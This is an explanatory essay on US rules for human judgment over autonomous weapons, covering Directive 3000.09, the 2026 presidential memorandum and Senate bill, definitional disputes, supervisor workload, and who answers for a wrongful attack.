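Rules on autonomous weapons are meant to settle before an attack how much say a person must have, whereas a review can show only afterward that a supervisor had no realistic chance to stop it. In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

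The latest published version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this wording, which Scharre describes as a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The directive covers armed vehicles and guided munitions that can select targets. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to the drones that searched the valley and surveyed the town, even if their pictures led to an attack.

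For the weapons it covers, the directive makes demands in three areas that affect the supervisor:

- *Testing* has to be realistic, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and has to look for unexpected emergent behaviour. If developers later change the software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.
- *Training* has to teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. The armed services must certify that operators have had this training.
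- *The interface* has to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot crews lacked exactly this understanding of what their launchers would do.

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or missions requires a new review. Whether a weapon needs senior review depends largely on who selects the target.

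| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones attack a tank formation that the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drones attack any tank of a certain model inside an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised battery defends a staffed base against a missile salvo | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| A drone jams enemy radars that it selects itself | Autonomous, but exempt because it is non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

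The Swedish drone that picked out an engineering vehicle by itself would probably count as autonomous under this test, even though people had drawn its map and set its limits.

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report waivers to it. AGORA reproduces the law in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

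The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise, and it doesn't mention workload. A weapon could therefore pass every review with one operator for each vehicle and then enter service with one operator for every twelve. People could disagree about whether that would count as a substantial change.

### Why nobody has to approve each attack

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. It also sets out how such a weapon can gain approval. It therefore does not require a person to approve each attack, because no weapon could meet both that requirement and the definition.

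A person can exercise judgment when deciding to use a weapon, before it starts operating. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that "human judgment" means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, but it can then operate by itself. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

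The word "appropriate" is also deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A battery that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to act, while a drone looking for a parked truck may have an hour.

The drawback of this flexibility is that two reviewers can apply the same words and reach opposite decisions. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the phrase reflects the value of human judgment, but criticises the revision for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as before. The organisation prefers a requirement for "meaningful human control".

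The glossary sets a firmer standard by requiring that an operator-supervised weapon let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon would fail this standard if the operator's veto always came too late, even if the veto control worked. But the definition applies to the weapon's design, and a design that gives an operator enough time with one weapon may not give them enough time with ten.

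### The June order and the planned command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. The memorandum does not cancel the existing directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

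Reviewing the rules annually could help keep them current with AI, but a weapon may spend years between its two senior reviews. If the standard changes during that time, operators may train for a different division of work from the one the weapon was built for.

The order also rescinds President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The order directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, links this to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.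 A supplier that wants to restrict autonomous use of its software now risks losing the contract, so any limits are more likely to come from the Pentagon or Congress.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 but needs authorisation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The planners say that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

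The most important item in the plan for supervisors may be an instruction to the armed services about career fields for robotics. Porat and colleagues' work with experienced operators suggests that people who supervise drones for a whole career could become much better at it than people who do the job only briefly. Vincent's list of milestones doesn't include a standard for how many vehicles one person may supervise.

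### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules as an attempt to spell out "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and give operators enough data to monitor them. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Reviewers would need these records to reconstruct how a mistake happened.

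Another requirement is a fail-safe that enables manual control. This makes sense for one vehicle with a good link. A supervisor with twelve drones can fly only one by hand, while the other eleven go unwatched. For a large group, an order to stop attacking and return to a safe area would probably be more useful.

The bill would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer weaken it just by revising its own directive. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be valuable because near misses are more common than disasters, and test results don't always reach the people who need them, as with Patriot before the 2003 shootdowns.

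The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure the weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both proposals, the office would have to take on more legal duties with far fewer people.

These provisions came from a committee draft and are not law. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. House and Senate negotiators have since agreed on a compromise, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and includes sections on autonomy requirements for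 uncrewed surface vessels and an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. It is uncertain how much of the Senate committee's framework survived.

### The argument over definitions

Suppose software at headquarters combines pictures from 30 unarmed drones, chooses a truck as a target and sends the truck's position to a guided bomb, which only flies to the position it receives. Reviewers who examine only the bomb may see nothing autonomous about it, although no person selected the truck.

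CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should therefore treat the targeting software as an autonomous weapon. This would be consistent with the current definition, which depends on what the operator does, not on what the machine is made of. The software's developers would then face the same testing and senior review requirements as drone makers.

It is difficult to decide which systems to include. CSIS would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that might cover a program that manages airspace or sets the order in which an analyst sees pictures. Three senior officials could not carefully examine every update to all of these programs. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors clarifying the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

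Small changes in wording can greatly change which weapons the rules cover. One 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress keeps the phrase "select and engage", while another congressional bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. Under the second bill, a drone that finds a tank by itself and then waits for approval would count as autonomous, because identifying a target alone is enough. The rules would then cover many weapons under management by consent, including those whose supervisors approve almost everything.

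### Britain and the Red Cross

Britain once defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* quotes a 2011 British definition that required an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon would qualify, so a government using this definition could reject autonomous weapons without giving up anything it planned to buy.

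Britain's 2022 policy on military AI is closer to the American one. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants stricter rules. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and ban those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also allow their use only where no civilians are present, and require enough supervision for a person to intervene in time. These are recommendations, but they would set rules on matters that the US directive leaves to case-by-case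 judgment.

### Forty proposals an hour

Any of these rules can fail if the supervisor has too much to do. Suppose twelve drones together propose 40 attacks an hour, and one supervisor has to approve each attack. To check a proposal properly, the supervisor has to look at the pictures, compare them with another source, look for civilians nearby and find out whether friendly troops have moved. If each check takes 90 seconds, 40 checks fill the whole hour, leaving no time to watch the drones or answer a message. Because proposals arrive irregularly, the queue also keeps growing.

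To stay within the 70% limit on utilization, the supervisor could handle at most 28 proposals an hour. Even then, the simple queueing model gives an average wait of three and a half minutes before a check begins, and a moving vehicle may be gone by then. If two supervisors shared the 40 proposals, each would be busy half the time and the average wait would fall to about 30 seconds. That would solve most of the problem but require twice the staff.

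A supervisor working alone will probably shorten the checks. At 15 seconds each, 40 checks take only ten minutes. Anyone reading the log will then see that a human decided promptly on every attack and had plenty of time left over.

Suppose two of the 40 proposals are wrong, and a full check catches 90% of wrong proposals while a 15-second check catches 30%. In a six-hour shift with 12 wrong proposals, full checks would miss about one and 15-second checks about eight. Switching to management by exception doesn't help, because a supervisor with 30 seconds to veto each attack can't finish a 90-second check even when only one proposal is waiting.

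Whether such an arrangement could pass the US rules depends on the pace of the demonstration. Before a weapon enters service, senior reviewers must verify that people have demonstrated appropriate judgment with it. A supervisor who receives one proposal every five minutes in a demonstration may do well, yet be overwhelmed when they arrive faster in combat. A useful test would run at the expected combat pace, include some deliberately wrong proposals and count how many of those the supervisor stops.

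A weapon with a nominal supervisor might also avoid the senior review. If an operator approves every target, the developer can argue that the operator selected the targets and that the weapon is therefore semi-autonomous. The directive allows such weapons to find and prioritise possible targets as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. A strict official could reply that a 15-second glance isn't control, but the directive doesn't define how much checking is enough. A weapon whose operator approves targets with little checking could therefore face less scrutiny than an openly autonomous one.

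### When should a person decide?

*Approval of each attack* puts the decision as close as possible to the event. A vehicle that was carrying soldiers at noon may be carrying refugees an hour later, and only someone looking at current information can account for this. The law of war also requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, a judgment that depends on the place and moment. The main objection is that approval has little value if the supervisor lacks time and information, as the 40 proposals show. Requiring approval also stops every attack when the communications link fails, which gives the enemy a reason to jam it.

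*Supervision with a veto* lets the machines act at their own speed and reserves the person's attention for problems. It is particularly valuable against repeated errors. If the software starts mistaking buses for army trucks and five buses are on the road, a supervisor who notices the first mistake can still save the other four. But an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. The omission errors in Skitka's experiment suggest that people are poor at noticing problems nobody has pointed out to them. They are least able to notice them when several machines act at once.

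*Judgment exercised beforehand* means that a commander sets limits on the targets, place and time, and the weapon acts within them. The commander can consult lawyers and intelligence officers without immediate time pressure, and the limits still apply when the communications link is down. Artillery already depends on this kind of judgment, because crews can't recall a shell after firing it. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for hours.

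The length of the search matters because the commander's information gets old. Suppose civilians enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one group enters during *t* hours is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/10)

The chance is under 2% with ten minutes of authority and 39% with five hours. A weapon limited to "military vehicles" also has to recognise when a crew is surrendering, and the limit doesn't ensure that it can.

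Commanders can combine these methods, and the ICRC's proposal combines the last two. Limits set beforehand seem necessary in every case, because a supervisor may become overloaded or lose contact at any time. How much approval to add depends on how quickly the situation can change and how long a check takes. A person usually has time to approve an attack on a parked truck in a town, but not the interception of a salvo of missiles approaching a ship. The limits for intercepting missiles can be very tight, though, because few other objects fly that way.

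### Who answers for a wrong attack?

A machine can't stand trial or pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on people and institutions. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Several people can therefore be responsible for different parts of the same mistake.

The supervisor is responsible for decisions they could actually make. Someone who approves an attack on a vehicle they know to be an ambulance may be guilty of a war crime. An honest mistake after a hurried check usually isn't a war crime, because such crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. Military law can still punish negligence as a failure of duty.

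The commander is responsible for choosing the weapon, setting its limits and deciding how many vehicles one person supervises. The directive also requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and operator training. A commander who sends one supervisor 40 proposals an hour, when tests covered only ten, would have trouble meeting that duty. Under international law, commanders can also be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented. This rule fits drones poorly because a drone can't commit a crime, so an inquiry has to focus on the commander's own decisions.

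*The developer* may be at fault for a hidden defect or a misleading test report, but victims have little chance of winning damages in US courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, relatives sued the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat. Developers therefore face more pressure from the Pentagon, which can reject a weapon or cancel a contract, than from the people a weapon harms.

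*The state* is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, regardless of who made the error. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. State responsibility can bring compensation without years of argument over individual fault, but it doesn't by itself make anyone correct the display or change the training.

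Inquiries often begin with the person who had the last chance to stop the attack. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a supervisor with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system. In the earlier bus example, the record would show only that the busy supervisor had a veto and didn't use it.

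The Senate committee's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" could ease this problem or make it worse. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly wanted people to keep authority over lethal force. The committee's text partly achieves this by requiring monitoring data and a means to intervene. As the Arms Control Association describes them, though, the requirements don't include a minimum time for a decision, so a supervisor could be held responsible without having time to use the data or intervene.

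The opposite danger is that nobody is held responsible. The supervisor can blame the workload, the commander can say the software was approved, and the developer can say it met the Pentagon's specifications. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon were autonomous enough, there could be no one it would be fair to hold responsible. His argument is less convincing for current weapons, because people still choose where to send them and how many to assign to each supervisor. Those choices can be reckless even when nobody could have predicted the particular error.

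An inquiry could start with what the supervisor was able to do. Did the display show the error or give access to evidence of it? Did the supervisor have time to check properly, given everything else that needed attention? Would an order to stop have reached the weapon? If any answer is no, the inquiry should turn to whoever approved that arrangement. To make this fair, the armed forces would need to record who decided how many vehicles each supervisor received, and let supervisors refuse more vehicles when they no longer have time to check the ones they have.
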